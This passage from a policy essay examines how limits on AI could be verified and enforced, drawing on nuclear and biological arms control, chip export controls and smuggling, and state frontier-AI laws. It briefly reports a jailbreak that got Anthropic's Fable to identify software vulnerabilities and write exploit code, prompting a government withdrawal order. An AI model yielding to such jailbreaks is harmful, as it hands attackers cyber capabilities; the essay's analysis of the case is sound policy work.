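It is harder to say whether weak verification made the ban ineffective. The treaty has never entered into force, yet in the 25 years after the vote only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. Some governments may have held back for other reasons, such as the cost of testing or having no need for new designs. Rejecting the treaty also weakened monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* points out that the Senate denied the United States the treaty's on-site inspections, which were meant to help settle doubtful cases.

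Negotiators could have avoided the gap by banning only the explosions they could detect. The United States and the Soviet Union had done roughly that in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. But they then had to estimate each explosion's size and argue about whether it was over the limit. Under a total ban, any detected explosion is a breach. A low compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft has a similar advantage, since any frontier-sized run that inspectors find is plainly over it.

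### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a much worse case. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. Solid evidence came only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

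By the standard Carter's officials used, this failed completely. A violation of the greatest military importance went unproven for well over a decade, and for most of that time the other members could do little about it.

The failure did not show that the ban was illegitimate. The Soviets lied about the anthrax because they accepted, at least in public, that the treaty forbade them such weapons, and Yeltsin's statement was an admission of wrongdoing. Other members did not conclude that the Soviet breach had released them from the treaty. The treaty did not stop its largest violator, but it was still of some use if the need for secrecy really did reduce the weapons' influence on world affairs.

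Countries that complied with the Biological Weapons Convention have less reason to complain about cheating than it may seem. The United States, for example, gave up little by complying. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* raises a more serious worry, that agreements that are hard to verify can create a false sense of security. A government that had neglected vaccines because it trusted the convention might have been worse off than with no convention.

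Later attempts to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty failed. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) blames disputes over trade secrets, biodefense research and export controls, but adds that the technology made those disputes worse. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to look closely at legitimate businesses. The chemical weapons treaty does let members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but none had ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

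### Iran and breakout time

In 2015, Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear program in a deal with the United States and five other powers. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the restrictions. They estimated that this "breakout time" was two or three months at the time of the negotiations. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take longer.

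Negotiators could estimate Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb, because this depends mainly on how much uranium a country has, how far it has already enriched it, and how many centrifuges it can run. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent (a bomb needs about 90 percent), and to run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. Iran could still have broken the deal, but the limits were meant to give other governments time to notice and respond.

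If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious undeclared site, the dispute could last up to 24 days under the nuclear deal. That was short compared with Iran's breakout time of about a year, though critics disliked the delay. President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran had also stopped allowing the deal's extra monitoring in 2021, but even under the original rules, a 24-day wait would have been about twice the breakout time.

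### A breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026 would set a limit on AI in the same way. Its author argues that an international pause should permit only those capabilities from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach dangerous ones, such as improving itself without human help or helping someone carry out a biological attack. If the pause forbade only dangerous models, a cheater who started just below the danger line might cross it before anyone could react. Because the estimate could easily be wrong, the two or three years are meant to ensure that the team would actually need at least one.

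Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold. A stricter limit on one could compensate for a looser limit on the other. The author would also have governments adjust the limits over time. If someone published a more efficient training method, governments might order developers to delete their best permitted models. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, governments would have to lower the limit on chips for everyone.

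This makes the proposal more robust against evasion, but it is hard on developers who comply. They lose chips or models because someone else cheated, which is a stronger grievance than seeing a rival escape punishment. A government could answer that the cheater has made the same chips more dangerous for everyone, but it would probably still owe the compliant developers some compensation.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development by two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a follower that waits before cheating can move faster. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.74. These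 figures come from a scenario and are not measurements of any real country.

Suppose that inspectors need five months to detect the secret program and the leader needs three more to respond (both figures are invented). The total is eight months:

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up | Detection and response | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
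| After one year | 8.61 months | 8 months | about 18 days |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 8 months | none: over two months late |

Verification that was adequate when the countries signed has become inadequate, even though the inspectors are just as good as they were and nobody broke the agreement before the follower did. To keep verification adequate after two years, inspectors would have to find the program within about 2.7 months, or the agreement would have to stop the countries from adding chips.

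Gan also calculates how much detection it takes to deter cheating, which turns out to be surprisingly little. With his illustrative payoffs, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and being caught in time leads to a race worth 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating worth

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than complying. Krass had noted decades earlier that experts on nuclear tests disagreed about whether to demand something like a 90 percent chance of detection or to trust that 30 percent would deter. Gan's result is close to the lower figure. But it assumes a government that weighs the odds sensibly, and one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be tolerable if success means a temporary lead. It is not if success could mean a catastrophe.

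The leader's response in Gan's model, restarting its own development, is also peculiar. It makes sense if the danger is falling behind a rival. But if the danger is that any developer may lose control of a powerful model, restarting adds a second source of danger, and a useful response would have to stop the follower's program. Doing that on a rival's territory could take much longer than three months, and might not be possible without force.

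### How quickly could inspectors detect a training run?

Inspectors' chances of detecting hidden training depend mostly on whether they know where to look. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal training at a site whose owner claimed to be running only finished models. The meter revealed most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still went undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it required 93 percent more compute to achieve the same result. A frontier run takes weeks or months, so detection within a day would leave plenty of time to respond. No comparable figure exists for a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest rewarding whistleblowers, who might reveal a site that satellites had missed.

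A government could also check training runs before they begin. The United Nations brief on verification describes a system in which developers give notice of large runs, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. This alone would only require reporting, but a government could build a licensing system on it. Few companies would have to cooperate, since one of them, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The brief expresses less confidence about building checks into the chips themselves. Experts' estimates of what that would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

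Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that better technology will settle disputes over verification. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a scientist's calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

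Daley expects the same conflict over AI and thinks it could worsen itself. Records that prove a data center stayed within the rules may also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its chips or how a company trains its models. AI tools will make it easier to extract such secrets from innocent-looking records, so governments will hand over less. Opponents of the agreement will then point to the gaps and demand stricter verification, which means more intrusion and more fear of spying. He recommends monitoring methods that let the inspected country check exactly what the inspectors collected, and joint tests of those methods before negotiators commit to a position. He admits that this would only slow the cycle.

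### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons weakens

Koonin doubts nuclear comparisons mainly because of what inspectors can see. The treaties also relied on detecting violations in time to respond, which is harder with AI. A government that discovers illegal missiles can demand their destruction, and afterwards the violator no longer has them. Nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy of a trained model, so Daley says that detecting a run after its owner has copied the model gives a government "information, not a warning". A government must therefore respond before training ends, even if the developer doesn't plan to use the model for another year.

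AI can also help build its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not enrich more uranium. AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, and each advance may shorten the time to the next. The September proposal forecasts that the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI will take less time than the fifth before it. Its author also thought AI was only one or two years from fully automating its own improvement, which is less than the breakout time the proposal requires. Governments would therefore have to delete the strongest existing models as well as stop the training of new ones. They could not delete the open-weight models, which the author put six to eight months behind the best.

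AI has no equivalent of counting centrifuges, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Inspectors can count chips, but estimating the breakout time, or how long it would take to build a dangerous model with those chips, requires guesses about future research. Two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the breakout time was three years or four months.

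Brown's double bind applies to AI only while dangerous training needs a great many chips. At that scale, cheating enough to matter requires an operation large enough for inspectors to find, and smaller violations gain little. But the nuclear powers could also tolerate small violations because each could still destroy the other, whatever weapons had been hidden. If a lead in AI could become permanent, as Daley thinks possible, a rival has no such protection.

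## US export controls on chips and on models

The Cold War treaties limited countries that had agreed to the limits. Since 2022 the United States has been trying to slow AI training in China without China's agreement, by restricting the sale of advanced chips. In June 2026 it used the same legal power to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw two models. Smugglers have evaded the chip controls on a large scale, while Anthropic obeyed the order within hours.

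The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export sensitive technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can publish a rule that applies to every exporter, or send a single company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a license for certain transactions.

### How many chips get through

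The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. These rules limit training indirectly, slowing it by making chips scarce and expensive, but they don't forbid training runs of any size.

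The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2023 that chip smuggling should ideally be limited to "tens or hundreds" of chips a year, well below what one AI lab needs, but warned that smugglers could probably manage thousands or tens of thousands. The true figure seems to have been higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, although the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

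Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The CNAS researchers extrapolated from reported cases, using a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown, such as the size of an order, and records how the totals spread out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used similar simulations but made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and the other from evidence of chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly match. Epoch AI also compared its results with an estimate from the publication ChinaTalk:

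| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from chips on sale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
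| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's result also depends heavily on a guess that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling becomes known, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10 percent, the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 percent.

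The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of that comes from two allegations, one in an American indictment and the other in Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. If either allegation is badly wrong, the total would be much lower. Separately, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is what one would expect from large-scale smuggling.

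### Prosecutions and penalties

In the largest criminal case so far, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI cautions that courts have yet to test most of the smuggling allegations. A much smaller case involving the firm Hao Global led to a plea deal over chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s. Singapore has arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

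CNAS blames the scale of smuggling partly on BIS's lack of money. Smugglers in three reported cases probably made a combined $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce every American export control. Fines could still deter smugglers in principle. If a smuggler has a 25 percent chance of paying a fine, the fine must exceed four times the profit, or about $190 million for the average of those three cases. CNAS calculates that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million. But fines deter smugglers only if officials punish the ones they detect, and historically officials have rarely punished anyone for smuggling American technology to China.

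CNAS recommends a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. It treats smuggling as a reason to enforce the controls better and does not suggest that the government therefore loses its right to impose them.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still avoid the export controls by renting one in another country. American rules generally permitted this, so Epoch AI left such arrangements out of its smuggling estimates.

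BIS closed this gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS already required licenses to supply the chips themselves to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in its May guidance. The new rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it largely exempts buyers headquartered in the US.

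Because the rule applies to exported chips, BIS did not have to argue that renting out computing power is an export. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The government also issued the rule as an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect before officials have considered the public's comments.

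### How a leaky control can delay training

A control that many people evade can still slow training, because the evaders get fewer chips and pay more for them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a given budget buys between half and two-thirds as many. At the rate the MIRI drafters use, 100,000 H100s would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. A developer that could get only 50,000 would still finish the run, but it would take about four months.

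The growth of frontier training gives another rough way to measure the delay. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that without the controls a developer would have k times as much compute as it has now. The time the frontier takes to grow by the same factor is

delay in years ≈ ln(k) / ln(5)

If the controls have halved a developer's compute (k = 2), they have set the developer back about five months. If they have cut its compute to a third, the delay is about eight months.

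The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time smuggling gained for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips legally or making its own. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones raises the total by 55 percent, a gain of a little over three months. The gain is less than two months at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about six at the high end. This estimate is crude because it assumes that training compute grows in proportion to the number of chips and that the shortage doesn't lead anyone to improve their algorithms. It also leaves out the most important number, how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if they could have bought freely. Nobody knows that number, so nobody can calculate the total delay.

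The indirect evidence suggests the delay is real. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. The controls are only part of the reason for the imbalance, because American companies also have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

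Chinese developers also behave as if the controls hurt them. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for several years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favors the controls, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive considers them the biggest barrier to Chinese AI.

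### Evidence that would count against a delay

A small gap between Chinese models and the best models doesn't show that the export controls have failed, because without the controls Chinese models might have been level or ahead. The strength of Chinese models is still the usual evidence cited for failure. According to the September proposal for an AI pause, open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were only six to eight months behind the best.

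CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This is evidence that the export controls were not making chips very scarce in China at that time, though low demand or cheap electricity can also lower rental prices.

If Chinese developers lose their overseas chips but keep releasing models as often as before, with equally large improvements, the November rule has probably delayed them very little. The controls would also lose their effect if China could make enough good chips of its own. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* warns that the controls give China a reason to develop its own technology and might help it leap ahead. China doesn't make enough good chips yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1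 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

The January 2026 loosening also makes the controls harder to judge. If the government licenses large numbers of H200s, Chinese developers will train bigger models without evading the controls, and the smuggling figures will fall because the limit has become weaker.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred the company from letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either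 model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train others. The government issued it because Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

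On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Lutnick's conditions, listed by DW, required Anthropic to look actively for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not comply.

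### The government's case

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the fullest public defense of the export controls, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly used the export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

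If that account is accurate, much of the usual procedure would have been unsuitable. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, during which anyone who learned of the flaw could have exploited it, and publishing detailed reasons might have taught attackers how. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. The order also led Anthropic to put a new filter in place in less than three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the government, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

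The case depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other people can check it on most of these models. If Anthropic is right, the order protected nobody, because an attacker could have used another model. So a limit can be futile even when everyone it binds obeys it.

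### Objections to the order

The next day, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), arguing that people should be able to find out which rules apply to them and adjust their conduct in advance. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and AI companies had no reason to expect that officials would use export controls this way. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, and the government has published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts.

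The department had already used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The article calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States. A private letter makes sense when officials want to block one suspicious sale without warning the buyer, but it is harder to justify for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

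Lawyers also doubted that the department had the authority. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on a large number of a model's answers, a process called distillation. This reply is weak because the rules exempt ordinary finished software from this kind of control, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The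 department also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but applied it worldwide.

Rozenshtein was more generous and called the legal basis plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. Yet in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

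Getting a court to settle the matter is difficult. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary requirements for rulemaking and judicial review, so challengers must mostly argue that an order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the order a week later. Because the government can impose and lift controls by letter, it may often do both before a judge rules.

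The most serious objection concerns why officials chose Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Under Nathanson's argument about selective punishment, Anthropic has no complaint about being singled out if officials acted because its model was uniquely dangerous, but it has a strong one if they acted because of the feud, even if Fable really was dangerous. The public can't tell which reason officials had, because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

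Some of the order's critics agree that governments may regulate AI. AI Village signed an open letter against the order, but its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies. Anthropic too thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These critics objected to how the government used its power, and most would have accepted a similar order from a body with published standards.

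### A voluntary framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes how it would work. The National Security Agency decides, through a classified process, which models the framework covers. Developers then give the government access to a covered model 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The order does not define a trusted partner or say when everyone else may use the model.

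The executive order says that it creates no mandatory licensing, but after June 12 companies had reason to doubt this. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. The law firm Steptoe said the group was about 20 organizations that the White House had approved, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

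Fuller's point about rulers whose officials do not follow the rules they announce fits the model controls better than the chip controls. The government could answer that the executive order only declined to create a new licensing power and left existing export controls alone. That is a fair reading of the text, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request will pay more attention to what happened to Anthropic. A proposal in War on the Rocks would create a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, so that officials who find a problem have a better option than emergency export controls. The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a veto by Congress. Either scheme would give the government a power much like the one it used in June, but developers would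 know the terms.

### Why obedience does not settle legitimacy

Anthropic complied quickly mostly because both models ran on servers it controlled, so it could withdraw them worldwide in an evening. It could not have done so if anyone had been able to download them. Chips also cannot be recalled once they are sold, and thousands of people handle them. So the June order was easy to enforce and the chip controls are hard, for reasons unrelated to the government's right to impose either.

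The objections to the order concern its secrecy, its legal basis and the choice of target, so they would be just as strong if Anthropic had secretly kept serving a few foreign customers. If all chip smuggling stopped, someone who thinks the United States has no right to hold back Chinese developers would have more to complain about, because the controls would hold those developers back more effectively.

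On the full-enforcement view, a limit is legitimate only if it is fully enforced. The chip controls would be illegitimate because smugglers evade them, whatever good they do. The June order easily met the enforcement requirement, so the view gives no reason to object to it, though the order could still be illegitimate on other grounds. A government that took the view seriously would have a reason to prefer targets it can reach instantly, such as a company with its models on its own servers, over the people it is more worried about.

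Evasion still matters for the chip controls because it reduces their effect. If smuggling lets Chinese developers make up only a few months of a longer delay, the controls are doing much of what the government wants. If it lets them make up nearly all of the delay, the government is restricting trade for almost nothing, and distributors who obey the rules lose business to those who don't. Whether the controls are worth their costs therefore depends partly on where the true figure falls within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

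The chip controls have procedural flaws too. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is sending "is informed" letters more often, and that Nvidia received some about its chips as recently as 2025. Still, BIS has published its main chip rules since 2022, and they apply to every exporter, so a company can usually look up whether it may sell a particular chip in a particular country.

### What a government owes to foreigners

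Both controls burden people who cannot vote in American elections. In a 2026 blog post, *America Switched Off My AI*, a paying customer in South Africa describes opening a program to test Fable and finding the model gone because of a US government order. The order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost the model too only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

American officials could say that a country may decide what it sells. When BIS forbids Nvidia to ship a chip to Shanghai, it is giving an order to a company over which it has ordinary authority. The order doesn't bind the would-be buyer, who only loses an opportunity. This argument is weaker for the remote-access rule, which in practice restricts whom a Malaysian data center may serve. A buyer who knows the conditions when ordering the chips can refuse them, and agrees to them by going ahead with the purchase.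 But if a government adds conditions after the sale, it is ruling people who neither voted for it nor agreed to its terms.

The Cairo Review gives three philosophical arguments that governments owe foreigners more. Aaron James holds that international trade is a shared practice whose rules must offer everyone fair gains. Restrictions aimed at China may put developing countries at a further disadvantage. Laura Valentini argues that global economic rules coerce people, so they must be justifiable to everyone they coerce. Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties of justice. AI may become as necessary to an economy as energy or water. None of the three arguments rules out every export control. Valentini's is the most demanding for a government that wants one, because the government must give foreigners a reason they could accept.

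Whether the government has such a reason depends on the purpose of the control. A Brazilian benefits as much as an American from a control that slows training that could endanger everyone, so he has a reason to accept it. He has much less reason to accept one meant to keep the United States ahead. BIS's press release mentions national security and America's position as "the global leader", but not any danger to other countries. The United States also sets no cap on its own developers, although they have most of the world's AI compute. A foreigner could reasonably ask why, if frontier training is so dangerous, the controls restrain the country with a tenth of the chips. An American official might answer that the danger depends on who has the technology, and that the world is safer if a democracy gets it first. Some foreigners will agree, but the rest are being asked to trust a government they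 cannot remove.

The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries because some people there might divert them. This may be unfair to a Malaysian company that has never diverted anything, since it needs a license when an American competitor in Malaysia usually does not. The government can say that American courts can reach the American company more easily. But the largest alleged smuggling scheme involved employees of an American manufacturer, so nationality is at best a rough guide to who can be trusted.

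At a minimum, a government that burdens foreigners without giving them a vote should publish its reasons, consult the countries affected, let honest buyers apply for a license and appeal a refusal, and keep the restriction as narrow as its purpose allows. There is a precedent for compromise from the 1980s, when the Pentagon wanted to refuse India a supercomputer because of India's nuclear program and ties to the Soviet Union, and the Commerce Department, after a long argument, licensed a less powerful one. Foreigners can also fairly ask for evidence that a control works. An eight-month delay in dangerous training might justify a good deal of lost business in Kuala Lumpur, but those losses achieve nothing if smuggling has already cancelled the delay.

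## Laws that rely on developers to declare themselves: the EU, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that rely mostly on developers to report on themselves, whereas the American export controls try to keep chips away from developers the government distrusts. Each law imposes duties on developers that train models above a compute threshold, but none caps training or makes developers wait for approval. The laws are still a useful test of partial enforcement, because a future cap would probably use their thresholds and also depend on developers to report honestly.

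### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Start date | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
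| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

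California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, and the law's fines do not apply to them.

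New York's original bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as MultiState explained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law and contains no such ban. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

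The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a license, except that the law gives the regulator no grounds for refusing the statement, which mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

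The federal government has tried to override such state laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) counted the state's frontier AI rules among the protections at risk. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and months later California was planning to strengthen SB 53. If Congress did override the state laws, it would be for reasons unrelated to whether anyone evades them.

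### What a regulator can do about silence

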